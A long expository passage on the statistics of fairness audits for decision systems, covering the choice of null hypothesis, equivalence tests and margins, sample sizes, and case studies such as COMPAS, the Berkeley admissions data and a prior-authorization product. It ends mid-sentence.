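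The method controls false certificates more strictly than false flags. It limits the chance of even one false certificate in the whole audit, but for flags it limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. At a 10% rate, an audit that flags 20 groups might typically include up to two false flags. Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly certifying one. This is a value judgement, and a company that had to withdraw a useful product over a false flag might disagree.

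The method uses the bootstrap to decide how much to allow for chance. It resamples the audit data with replacement several hundred times and records how much the groups' results change. It then sets an allowance large enough to cover all the groups at once. In the simplest version, the allowance is inversely proportional to the group's share of the sample, so the result for a group half as large has to beat the threshold by twice as much.

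More data therefore help the owner of a good system. In one simulation, a model's errors grew along a scale from 0 to 1, and the method had to certify the stretches where the average squared error was below 0.5. It certified 14.5% of the qualifying stretches with 100 observations and 70.9% with 1,600. It issued at least one false certificate in 10.5% of the smaller audits and 6.5% of the larger ones, against a limit of 10% that is reliable only in large samples. In a harder simulation, where every stretch was almost exactly at the threshold, it issued at least one false certificate in 17% of audits with 400 observations and 9.5% of those with 1,600.

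Cherian and Candès also applied the method to COMPAS. To test the developer's claim that a high-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, they calculated a lower bound on the difference between the two groups instead of checking whether it was non-significant. They concluded with 90% confidence that, among defendants labelled high risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. When they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average, they flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

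*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also uses the term "certification", but with almost the opposite meaning. The null hypothesis is that every group's disparity is zero, and the algorithm returns "Model fairness certified" if the p-value is at least 0.05. Equivalently, it certifies the model whenever the confidence region for the disparities contains zero.

The paper describes this as a rigorous guarantee, but its 5% limit protects the system's owner. In large samples, the confidence region misses the true disparities about 5% of the time, so a system with no disparities fails certification about that often. The method does not limit how often an unfair system is certified.

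Less data makes such a certificate more likely because it produces a wider region, which is more likely to contain zero. By the power figures given earlier, a system that selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B would get a certificate in about 20% of audits with 385 people per group and 71% of audits with 100 per group. Careless data collection has a similar effect. If a clerk records one in five decisions wrongly, at random, the recorded selection rates become 50% and 44% on average, and the chance of a certificate with 385 people per group rises from about 20% to about 61%.

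In another example, the paper uses data on 2,174 people to compare how often Black and white defendants labelled high risk by COMPAS reoffended. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points, so the system fails certification. If a quarter of the data had given the same estimate, the interval would have been about twice as wide, from −0.2 to 7.8 points, and the system would have passed. Even the original interval is too narrow, because it treats the rate for white defendants as known exactly when it is an estimate from the same sample.

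The paper flags groups by testing the hypothesis that a disparity is at least a chosen size. The same test could support a better certificate. An auditor who rejected the hypothesis could certify that the disparity was smaller, with at most a 5% chance of certifying a disparity that was actually that large. A second test could do the same for disparities in the opposite direction.

### The optimist and the pessimist

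The choice of null hypothesis matters most for small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an "optimist", who assumes a model is fair until there is evidence otherwise, and a "pessimist", who assumes it is unfair. Both consider a model fair if it performs well enough for every group, for example with at least 70% accuracy in each, even if its performance differs between groups.

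If a model is right for a share $m$ of the $n$ people sampled from a group, the optimist calculates an upper bound on its true accuracy there:

$$m + 1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}.$$

The optimist calls the model unfair only if this bound falls below the required level for at least one group. The pessimist subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and calls the model fair only if the resulting lower bound is above the required level for every group. In Himmelreich and colleagues' example, the required level is 70% and the group has 1,000 members, so the optimist calls the model unfair if its observed accuracy for that group is below 67%. The same formulas give these results for other group sizes.

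| People in the group | Optimist calls the model unfair at or below | Pessimist accepts the group at or above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 correct predictions | 9 correct predictions |
| 100 | 62 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 675 | 724 |

In practice, the optimist gives small groups less protection. A model that is right for only five people in a group of ten still passes a 70% standard. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that the standard is nominally the same for every group, which they regard as a minimum requirement of justice. But the optimist objects to a small group's result only when it is much worse than a large group's would have to be.

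The pessimist has the opposite problem, because one tiny group can prevent approval. Himmelreich and colleagues applied both rules to models trained on 18 standard datasets and calculated the highest level of accuracy at which each model would count as fair under each rule. The group with the lowest bound determines this level. That group always had at least 27 members under the optimist's rule, but it had ten or fewer in five of the 18 datasets under the pessimist's.

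In the COMPAS data, the optimist would call the model fair up to an accuracy of 99.4%, a limit set by the group of 1,563 Black men aged 25 to 45. The pessimist would call it fair only up to 79.1%, because of six Native American men in the same age range. Both figures are inflated because the accuracy calculations include people whose data helped train the models. In another dataset, a group of one person gave the pessimist a lower bound of −0.11. Accuracy can't be negative, so the pessimist could not certify any level.

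The pessimist's formula is also too lenient in some cases. If every prediction for a group is correct, the term under the square root is zero, so a pessimist using the formula would clear a group with a single member. An exact calculation shows that a group needs at least nine members before the pessimist can justifiably clear it. A model with 70% accuracy gets eight predictions in a row right about 6% of the time, so a perfect record for eight people is not significant evidence of an accuracy above 70%.

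Himmelreich and colleagues also worry that the optimist's rule could encourage owners to "look the other way" instead of collecting more data. To test this, they trained models on increasing shares of the data from the group that determined the result. The optimist's figure generally rose with more data, so they found no sign of a perverse incentive in these datasets. But the extra data also helped to train the models. If an owner's model is already finished, more audit data usually lower the upper bound by bringing it closer to the model's true accuracy, so the owner has a reason to stop collecting.

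### Who has to prove what

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof. If the law presumes that a system complies, the auditor has to prove a violation, and an owner who is free to withhold data has little reason to release any. If the law presumes that the system does not comply, the owner has to provide enough evidence to show that it does.

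The case for presuming unfairness is strong when an owner wants a certificate, because the owner usually holds the data, can often collect more, and benefits from the approval. The case is weaker when a regulator wants to punish someone. A small employer with few applicants may be unable to prove that its system is fair, and a fine would then punish it for being small. An auditor can test the same data under both presumptions, then flag the system, certify it, or report that the evidence is insufficient for either.

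Small employers would have an easier time if auditors could run systems on inputs they choose, which Cen and Alur regard as the minimum access for a meaningful audit. An auditor could then score thousands of test applicants even if only 200 people had applied for the job. But the results would show how the system treats the test applicants, who might differ from real ones.

Cen and Alur also criticise New York City's Local Law 144, which they read as requiring a "statistically significant" audit of hiring tools. The city's enforcement agency says it has set no such requirement, but the criticism applies to any rule with this wording. A test can give significant evidence against its null hypothesis but never for it. If the null hypothesis is that groups have equal selection rates, and the rates are in fact equal, only about one audit in twenty will be significant at the 5% level, however much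 data the tool's owner provides. A rule that demands significance should therefore name the null hypothesis.

In US employment law, disparate impact means that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, whether or not the employer intended it. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. It is now part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. A plaintiff can use a significance test to argue that chance does not explain a gap in selection rates. The null hypothesis is that there is no gap, so a non-significant result weakens the plaintiff's case without proving that the employer was fair. The federal government is now pulling back from enforcing the doctrine. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity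 Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, interprets the law's disparate-impact provisions in an unconstitutional way. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, but it does emphasise that plaintiffs must prove that a practice caused the disparity and was unreasonable. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

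### How an owner can get a clean result

If a non-significant result counts as a pass, a system's owner can make a pass more likely without changing the system. Suppose the system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and passes if no comparison in the audit is significant. The table starts from an audit with 385 people per group and shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Owner's choice | Chance of passing |
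|---|---|
| Compare 385 people from each group | 20% |
| Use only 100 people from each group | 71% |
| Collect five separate samples of 385 per group and submit the most favourable | 67% |
| Merge group B with a group three times as large that the system selects at 50% | 86% |
| Add nine independent comparisons with no gap and apply a Bonferroni correction | 48% |

Some of these choices have innocent explanations. An employer may have only 100 applicants from each group, and correcting for multiple comparisons is good practice. An outsider who sees only the final p-value can't tell whether the owner made these choices in order to pass the test.

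If unfairness is the null hypothesis, a system's owner no longer benefits from a small sample, because a smaller sample makes approval harder to get. Adding comparisons doesn't help the owner either if the system has to pass all of them. But the owner can still gain by repeating the audit. A system whose gap exactly equals the margin has up to a 5% chance of approval each time, so five independent attempts give it up to a 23% chance of at least one approval. Cen and Alur warn that auditors who repeat tests need to account for this, and that reusing the same data in several audits also invalidates the usual guarantees.

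Merging groups can hide a disparity under either null hypothesis. In the example, the merged group has a selection rate of 47.5%, 2.5 points below group A's. With enough data, an auditor could correctly certify that this gap is below 10 points, even though the system selects 40% of group B. The auditor or regulator should therefore set the groups and the period the data cover before anyone sees the results, and require the owner to report every audit.

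### The direction of a test

An auditor can run a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction, with either fairness or unfairness as the null hypothesis. The choice to use a one-tailed test is therefore separate from the choice of null hypothesis.

A one-tailed test gives a large p-value when the difference in the sample is in the opposite direction from the one being tested. In the running example, a test for a lower selection rate in group A gives a p-value of 0.80, because group A's rate was higher. If the difference in the opposite direction is very large, the p-value is close to 1.

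*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) treated a non-significant result as the absence of a violation. Joshi trained four models to predict whether people released from prison would reoffend and tested them for bias against Black people under several definitions of fairness. One definition, treatment equality, requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same for both races. Joshi's one-tailed test counted only a higher ratio for Black people as a violation.

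Three of the models violated this definition. For the fourth, a logistic regression, the ratio was 0.139 higher for white people. The test statistic was 5.52 and the p-value was 1, but a two-tailed test with the same statistic would have given a p-value below one in ten million. Joshi nevertheless lists the logistic regression as the only model that shows no significant disparity and does not violate treatment equality.

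Joshi interprets the same pattern differently elsewhere in the paper. Predictive parity requires people with a favourable prediction to be equally likely to stay out of prison, whatever their race. All four models had a p-value of 1 on this definition, with test statistics from 14 to 44. Joshi reports a significant violation that is unfair to white people and calls it "reverse discrimination". This fits the numbers better than "no violation", but a two-tailed test would have made the violation explicit.

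The size of these test statistics is doubtful. Joshi divided the data into 250 parts, trained each model 250 times with a different part held out, and treated the results as 250 independent observations. For the logistic regression, the rates of favourable predictions differed by 2.3 percentage points with a test statistic of 31.76, which implies a standard error of about 0.07 points. An ordinary comparison of the two rates across the 25,750 people in the paper's prediction tables would have a standard error of about 0.56 points. If Joshi's method understates the standard error as much for treatment equality, the difference of 0.139 could be due to chance.

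### When more data cannot settle the question

A null hypothesis can also concern the cause of a difference. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men and 34.6% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, so a test rejects the null hypothesis of equal admission rates.

Two years later, the statistician Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within departments and found no significant differences. Women had applied more often to departments that admitted few people of either sex. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees showed no pattern of discrimination. The case became a standard example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data further.

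Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, examine which causal assumptions this conclusion needs. They first assume that sex may affect applicants' choice of department, that sex and department may both affect admission, and that no hidden factor affects more than one of these three variables. They also assume that the way people were selected into the data did not distort it. The question is then whether sex affects admission directly, apart from its effect on the choice of department.

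They compare four notions of fairness. The observational notion requires men and women to have equal admission rates within each department. The interventional notion requires the rates to stay equal if someone assigned applicants' sex and department. The counterfactual notion requires each applicant to get the same decision if their sex were different and their department the same. The graphical notion requires sex to have no direct causal effect on admission.

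Under these assumptions, unequal admission rates within a department violate all four notions, so rejecting the hypothesis of equal rates is evidence against all of them. Equal rates, however, do not establish all four. Suppose a department tosses a coin for each applicant and admits men on heads and women on tails. It admits half of each sex on average, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. This department satisfies the observational notion but violates the counterfactual and graphical ones.

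Bhadane and colleagues therefore call the causal question "undecidable" when a test does not reject equal rates within departments. But they also call such a system fair in the observational sense, which goes too far because the test may have missed a difference.

They then allow for a hidden factor that affects both the choice of department and admission. The statistician William Kruskal had raised this objection to the original analysis, using the applicant's state of residence as an example. Skill in a particular subject could be another such factor. Admission rates within departments can then differ even if sex has no direct effect on admission, and can be equal even if it does, so comparing the rates is no longer a valid test for a direct effect.

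A weaker test is still possible. Suppose sex has no direct effect, and let $q$ be the share of all applicants whom a certain department would admit if they applied there. This share is the same for men and women, because Bhadane and colleagues still assume that no hidden factor is linked to sex. The share of men who apply to the department and get in can't exceed $q$, and neither can the share of women. Similarly, the share of either sex who apply there and are unsuccessful can't exceed $1-q$. For every department $d$, it follows that

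$$\max_{s} P(d, \text{admitted} \mid s) + \max_{s} P(d, \text{rejected} \mid s) \le 1,$$

where $s$ is the applicant's sex. These conditions are called the instrumental-variable inequalities. A violation would count against the interventional, counterfactual and graphical notions of fairness at once. If the inequalities hold, the data are compatible with a direct effect of sex and with no such effect.

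Bhadane and colleagues tested the inequalities on data from the six largest departments, using a Bayesian method that drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data. None violated the inequalities. They conclude that the inequalities almost certainly hold and that fairness is undecidable from these data.

This near-certainty does not show that the university was fair, because the test had almost no chance of finding discrimination. The left side of the inequality can't exceed the share of men who applied to the department plus the share of women who did. None of the six departments received more than a third of either sex's applications, so the sum could not exceed two thirds. Every department could have admitted all of its male applicants and none of its female ones without violating the inequalities, even if more people with the same preferences had applied.

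An experiment could address the question more directly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl imagined one in which female applicants keep their choice of department but state on the form that they are male. If the committees' decisions changed, that would be evidence of a direct effect of sex, whatever hidden factors had influenced the original applications.

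## How to show that group differences are small enough

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the groups differ by at least some margin, so rejecting it supports the claim that a system treats them nearly alike. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) trace the method to drug research, where statisticians wanted to show that a cheaper new drug worked as well as an existing one.

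### The procedure for one rate

The auditor and the employer agree on the margin, 10 percentage points in the running example, before anyone sees the data. The gap could exceed the margin in either direction, so the auditor runs two one-tailed tests, each at the 5% level. One tests the hypothesis that group A's selection rate is at least 10 points higher than group B's, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is at least 10 points lower. If the auditor rejects both hypotheses, they can certify that the gap is below 10 points.

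On the running example's data, the p-value is about 0.29 for the test against a ten-point advantage for group A and about 0.01 for the test against a ten-point advantage for group B. The auditor can rule out only the advantage for group B, so the system gets no certificate.

A confidence interval gives the same answer in one step. The auditor calculates the 90% interval for the gap,

$$\hat p_A-\hat p_B \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n_A}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n_B}},$$

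where $\hat p_A$ and $\hat p_B$ are the selection rates in the sample and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people. The auditor then compares the interval with the margin:

- If the whole interval lies inside the margin, the groups are close enough.
- If the whole interval lies beyond the margin on one side, the groups are too different.
- Otherwise the audit is inconclusive.

In the running example, the interval runs from 6 points in favour of group B to 18 points in favour of group A, so the audit is inconclusive. The audit uses a 90% interval because that leaves 5% in each tail. A true gap can't exceed the margin in both directions at once, so wrongly concluding "close enough" requires a mistake in only one tail. In reasonably large samples, "close enough" and "too different" are each wrong at most about 5% of the time. The procedure therefore limits both kinds of mistake, unlike an ordinary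 significance test, but it sometimes gives no verdict.

The procedure also gives sensible results for the two vendors whose p-values were misleading. For the vendor with 10,000 applicants per group and a p-value of 0.03, the 90% interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7 points, so the groups are close enough under a five-point margin even though their difference is statistically significant. For the vendor with 30 applicants per group and a p-value of 0.80, the interval runs from −18 to 25 points, so the result is inconclusive.

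### How many people the auditor needs

If the true gap is zero and both rates are near $p$, the number of people per group for 80% power is about

$$n=\frac{2p(1-p)(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the margin. Both tests have to reject, so each may fail only 10% of the time, which is where the 1.282 comes from. With rates near 50% and a five-point margin, this comes to about 1,700 people per group. An ordinary test needs about 1,570 per group for 80% power to detect a five-point gap, so certifying a system with no gap costs only slightly more than a well-planned search for one.

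A system with a small but acceptable gap needs a much larger audit.

| Margin | People per group if the true gap is zero | People per group if the true gap is half the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 430 | 1,240 |
| 5 points | 1,710 | 4,950 |
| 2 points | 10,700 | 30,900 |
| 1 point | 42,800 | 124,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the required sample size. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) gives the same rule for estimating a gap between two groups, and shows that to estimate the largest gap among many groups, the sample must also grow in proportion to the number of groups.

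With a five-point margin and rates near 50%, no system can pass until the audit covers about 540 people per group.

### A company's evaluation of its own product

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* applies this kind of reasoning to a product in use. Prior authorization is a check US health insurers make before agreeing to pay for a treatment. Anterior's software reads a patient's records and the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approval or review by a person, never refusal. The company compared these recommendations with the decisions of trained nurses in 7,166 cases and counted every disagreement as an error. It compared groups by error rate instead of approval rate because medical need can differ between groups.

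The company's evaluation used a margin of five percentage points and 95% intervals, which are stricter than the usual 90%.

| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | p-value | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Power to detect a five-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8% and 6.3% | 0.364 | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51 or over | 6,786 | 5.8% and 6.3% | 0.429 | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
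| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7% and 7.3% | 0.798 | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9% and 5.7% | 0.920 | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |

The two comparisons with the least data have the highest p-values, and the interval for race is more than three times as wide as the one for sex.

The interval for race lies just inside the margin, so the groups count as close enough under the evaluation's own rule. Anterior still called the result inconclusive, partly because of the low power. That is a weak reason once the interval is known, because the interval already reflects the small sample. A second analysis gave a better reason. Some guidelines produce more errors than others, so the company adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic at a time. The three adjusted intervals for race ran from −4.72 to 5.50, −5.01 to 5.69 and −5.79 to 4.67 points,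 and each extends past the margin.

Even this result depends on the choice of a 95% interval. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, the corresponding 90% intervals would all fall inside the margin, the closest by about 0.05 points. "Inconclusive" is a sensible description of evidence this close to the margin, but a company that had chosen the conventional 90% level in advance could have issued a certificate from the same data.

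The results for sex and age are more secure. In both the adjusted and unadjusted main analyses, every interval for them would fit inside a two-point margin. When the company repeated the adjusted analyses without the cases that had missing characteristics, adjusting for race left far fewer cases, and the intervals for age and socioeconomic status occasionally crossed the five-point margin.

Race was also recorded in only about one case in eight, because the company used it only where the clinical documents mentioned it. If error rates are different for patients whose documents leave race out, the result doesn't apply to them. And the error rate combines wrongful approvals with unnecessary reviews, so two groups could have the same rate even if one had more wrongful approvals and the other had more unnecessary reviews. These mistakes affect patients very differently, because an unnecessary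 review delays care.

### Choosing the margin

A margin of five percentage points is large relative to error rates of 6% to 7%. If the system made errors in 6% of cases for one group and 10.9% for another, the gap would be within the margin, but the second group's error rate would be about 80% higher. The unadjusted interval for race includes an error rate 3.7 points higher for non-white patients than for white patients, which is about 50% higher in relative terms. Anterior justifies the margin only by calling it the smallest difference considered material in this kind of work, without saying who considers it so or why.

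An auditor could instead express the margin as a ratio, as the four-fifths rule does. The table compares that rule with a five-point margin. The sample sizes give 80% power when the groups have equal rates and the auditor checks both directions.

| Higher group's rate | Lowest rate within five points | People per group | Lowest rate within four-fifths | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,710 | 40% | 340 |
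| 20% | 15% | 1,100 | 16% | 1,380 |
| 6% | 1% | 390 | 4.8% | 5,390 |

The five-point margin is stricter than the ratio margin at a rate of 50% but far more lenient at 6%. A difference can be converted into the number of extra people affected, so five points among 100,000 requests is 5,000 people. A ratio measures how unequal the groups' chances are. For rare outcomes, an auditor should normally set a ratio or a much smaller difference, although the audit will then need more people. The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections, so the agreement has to specify which.

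A system's owner benefits from a wide margin. In drug regulation, the regulator sets the margin. A generic drug normally has to deliver between 80% and 125% as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original, and the whole 90% confidence interval must fall within those limits. Fairness audits in general have no comparable standard, so whoever commissions the audit chooses the margin. A regulator, or an employer together with the people it assesses, could set it by asking how much extra harm to one group would justify changing the system.

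For some of their tests, Liu and Gandy instead suggest calculating the margin as the smallest effect that the test could detect with a chosen power. This is useful for describing an audit's precision, but as a fairness standard it creates the wrong incentive, because a smaller sample can detect only larger effects and would therefore allow a wider margin.

Testing for exact equality, which some auditors may prefer because it avoids the argument, only works while samples are small. Suppose a system selects 50% of group A and 49.5% of group B. An ordinary test is significant in about 61% of audits with 100,000 people per group, and in practically all audits with a million. Few employers would call the system unfair on that evidence. Liu and Gandy give this as one of their reasons for using equivalence tests. With a five-point margin, an equivalence test on a million people per group would certify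 the system, because the interval for the difference would run from about 0.4 to 0.6 points.

### A bound for every cut-off

Showing that the groups' selection rates are close at one cut-off doesn't show that they are close at others. To cover all cut-offs, the auditor can put an upper limit on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the groups' selection rates at any cut-off.

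The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality makes this easy. For a random sample of $n$ people from one group, it states that the sample's cumulative distribution differs from the group's true one by more than $\varepsilon$ at some score with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The auditor allows a 2.5% chance of error for each group and solves for $\varepsilon$. If each sample curve is within its allowance of the true curve everywhere, the true distance $D$ can exceed the sample distance $\hat D$ by at most the sum of the two allowances. With 95% confidence, therefore,

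$$D \le \hat D+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n_A}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{2n_B}}.$$

The auditor adds about 0.094 to the observed distance with 1,000 people per group, and about 0.030 with 10,000. The observed distance is never quite zero, because chance alone is enough to separate the two sample curves. The table shows what to expect when the groups have identical distributions.

| People per group | Amount added | Average observed distance | Resulting upper bound |
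|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.013 |

The auditor needs about 8,000 people per group for an 80% chance of certifying that the gap is at most five points at every cut-off, compared with 1,700 for a single cut-off near the median. The inequality is conservative, so a more refined method might need fewer people. But the inequality holds for distributions of any shape and samples of any size.

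The same allowance gives a lower bound. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 10 and 20, the distance is about 0.16. If an auditor observed that distance in a sample of 1,000 people per group, the true distance would be between about 0.07 and 0.25. Under a five-point margin, the auditor could report that the groups differ too much.

An upper bound of 0.03 means that the groups' selection rates differ by at most three percentage points at any cut-off an employer chooses. The bound covers all cut-offs at once, so it still holds if the employer chooses one after reading the audit. But it limits the difference between the selection rates, not their ratio. An employer who interviews only the very best applicants might select 4% of one group and 1% of the other, which is within the bound even though one group's selection rate is four times the other's. The bound also doesn't apply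 if an employer uses different cut-offs for different groups.

An auditor who knows that the employer selects about 4% of applicants should test the ratio of selection rates at that cut-off directly. This takes about 8,300 people per group under the four-fifths rule, by the same calculation as before.

### Tests based on the Wasserstein distance

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures how many people fall on different sides of a cut-off, but not how many points separate them. The Wasserstein distance measures the points. For a single score, it pairs the lowest scorer in one group with the lowest in the other, the median with the median, and so on, then averages the gaps:

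$$W_p=\left(\int_0^1\left|F^{-1}(u)-G^{-1}(u)\right|^p du\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ and $G^{-1}(u)$ are the scores at percentile $u$ in the two groups. With $p=1$, the distance is the average gap between these scores, and a larger $p$ gives more weight to large gaps. For the normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 20, the distance is about 8 points with $p=1$ and exactly 10 with $p=2$.

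del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2018), in *A Central Limit Theorem for L_p transportation cost*, use this distance for an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the distance is at least a chosen threshold $\Delta_0$, so a rejection supports the claim that the groups are close. The test rejects when the sample value of $W_p^p$ is below $\Delta_0^p$ by more than 1.645 standard errors, for a test at the 5% level. The 5% limit on false certificates holds only in large samples. In simulations with $p=2$ and a true distance exactly at the threshold, the test gave a false certificate 7.4% of the time with 50 people per group and 5.1% with 2,000. When the true distance was 70% of the threshold, it gave a correct certificate 51% of the time with 50 people per group and 93% with 200.

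del Barrio and colleagues then looked at a model that predicts high incomes in the Adult dataset, and altered the data step by step to bring the predictions for men and women closer. The impact ratio reached 0.8 once the squared distance fell below 0.00225. They conclude that controlling the Wasserstein distance also controls the impact ratio. That holds for this model and this cut-off but not in general. If everyone in group A scores 49.9 and everyone in group B scores 50.1, the distance is only 0.2 points, and a cut-off of 50 selects all of group B and nobody from group A.

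A more recent test, from *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026), uses the same distance but the opposite null hypothesis, that a model predicting a number is fair. The test measures how far the data would have to move, in Wasserstein distance, for the model to meet a fairness criterion exactly, and rejects fairness if that distance is larger than chance would explain. In the paper's simulations, it took about 2.7 seconds per experiment, compared with 36 for a permutation test.

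Despite its name, the test covers only criteria about averages, such as equal average predictions or equal average errors, so it would miss a difference in spread between groups with the same average. It also can't certify that a model is fair. Li and colleagues tested six models that predict the final grades of Portuguese school pupils. For grades in Portuguese, all six had p-values of 0.03 or less. For grades in mathematics, the p-values ran from 0.08 to 0.72, and Li and colleagues correctly report no significant violation rather than fairness. The average gaps between girls and boys in mathematics were at most 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 20, which sounds small, but without confidence intervals a reader can't tell how large the true gaps might be. Their framework allows a tolerance, but the null hypothesis is still that the model is fair within that tolerance.

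### Tests based on maximum mean discrepancy

To compare two samples, Liu and Gandy measure distance by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their null hypothesis is that the MMD is at least the margin, and they offer two ways to decide when to reject it.

One way uses a normal approximation, which works well when the margin is large. With a small margin, it can produce too many false certificates, even in moderately large samples. This happens because the sample MMD doesn't follow a normal distribution when the groups are identical, and the approximation gets worse as the true distance approaches zero. This is a problem for fairness audits, which usually need a small margin.

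The other method uses the bootstrap and the same reasoning as the bound for every cut-off. The auditor resamples each group to estimate how far a sample typically strays from its source, and uses the result to set an allowance for that group. The auditor certifies closeness only if the observed distance plus both allowances is below the margin. In large samples this keeps the rate of false certificates at or below the chosen level, but the method is cautious, so it needs more data to certify a system whose true difference is below the margin.

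The margin is harder to interpret, because the MMD depends on the kernel. For the normal distributions with standard deviations of 10 and 20, a Gaussian kernel with a width of 10 points gives an MMD of 0.31, and one with a width of 50 points gives 0.08. With a margin of 0.1, the system would fail under the narrow kernel and could pass under the wide one. The auditor therefore has to set the kernel along with the margin, and neither translates directly into selection rates. For a single score used with a cut-off, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound is much easier to explain to an employer.

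### What computer scientists have proved about sample sizes

Computer scientists have studied how many samples any method needs to compare two unknown distributions. They usually consider a system that sorts people into $k$ categories, and measure the distance between groups by total variation. This is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of categories, whether or not the set is defined by a cut-off.

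The choice of distance matters a great deal, as four examples show.

| Difference between the groups | Largest gap at any cut-off | Average gap in points ($W_1$) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mean, standard deviations of 10 and 20 | 0.16 | 8 | 0.32 |
| Everyone in group A scores 49.9, everyone in group B 50.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Everyone scores 80, except 1% of group B who score 0 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
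| Group A gets only even scores from 2 to 100, group B only odd ones from 1 to 99 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

In the last example, the two groups' pass rates differ by at most two percentage points at any cut-off, yet you can tell each person's group from their score. This would hardly matter to an employer who only checks whether applicants pass a cut-off. It could matter a lot if each number stood for a job advert and the system decided who saw which advert.

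The easier problem is to tell equal distributions from ones at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart. A method that solves it limits both kinds of mistake, but it promises nothing about distributions that are close without being equal. Since real groups are hardly ever exactly equal, an auditor would rather tell distributions within $\varepsilon_1$ of each other from ones at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, work out what this costs. Leaving out constants, a sufficient number of samples is

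$$\max\left(\frac{\sqrt k}{\varepsilon_2^2},\;\frac{k^{2/3}}{\varepsilon_2^{4/3}}\right)+k\max(r,\,r^2),\qquad\text{with } r=\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2^2.$$

They also prove that no method can improve the second term by more than a factor of about $\log k$. The first term is the sample size needed to tell equal distributions from distant ones, and the second is the additional sample size needed to tolerate small differences. With many categories, the first term grows like $k^{2/3}$ and the second almost like $k$. Raising the number of categories from a thousand to a million makes the first term about 100 times as large and, if $\varepsilon_1$ is a fixed fraction of $\varepsilon_2$, the second at least about 500 times as large.

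The number of extra samples needed depends on $r$ rather than on the simpler ratio $\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_2$, a result that Canonne and colleagues found surprising. Distinguishing 0.02 from 0.1 and distinguishing 0.1 from 0.5 both involve a factor of five, but the second term in the formula is ten times as large for the first pair.

Other distances can require fewer samples. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), a tester that compares a sample with a known distribution needs about $k/\log k$ samples to tolerate small differences in total variation, but only about $\sqrt k/\varepsilon^2$ to tolerate small differences in chi-squared distance. Chi-squared distance squares the gap in each category and divides by the known probability, so a gap in a rare category counts heavily. Fewer distributions therefore qualify as close, and those that do are easier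 to tell from distant ones.

Most fairness audits should avoid total variation unless the decision depends on arbitrary combinations of categories. The number of people needed for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound depends only on the margin, whether the score has five possible values or a million, because the bound only compares the share of each group below each cut-off.

### Audits that stop when the evidence is strong enough

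All the tests so far require a sample size fixed in advance. An auditor monitoring a system in use would rather check the results as they come in, but repeating an ordinary test each time new data arrive raises the overall false alarm rate.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this with an imaginary gambler who suspects that the system is unfair. The null hypothesis is that the average output is the same in both groups. The gambler starts with 1 dollar. At each step the auditor looks at one person from each group, and the gambler's wealth changes from $K_{t-1}$ to

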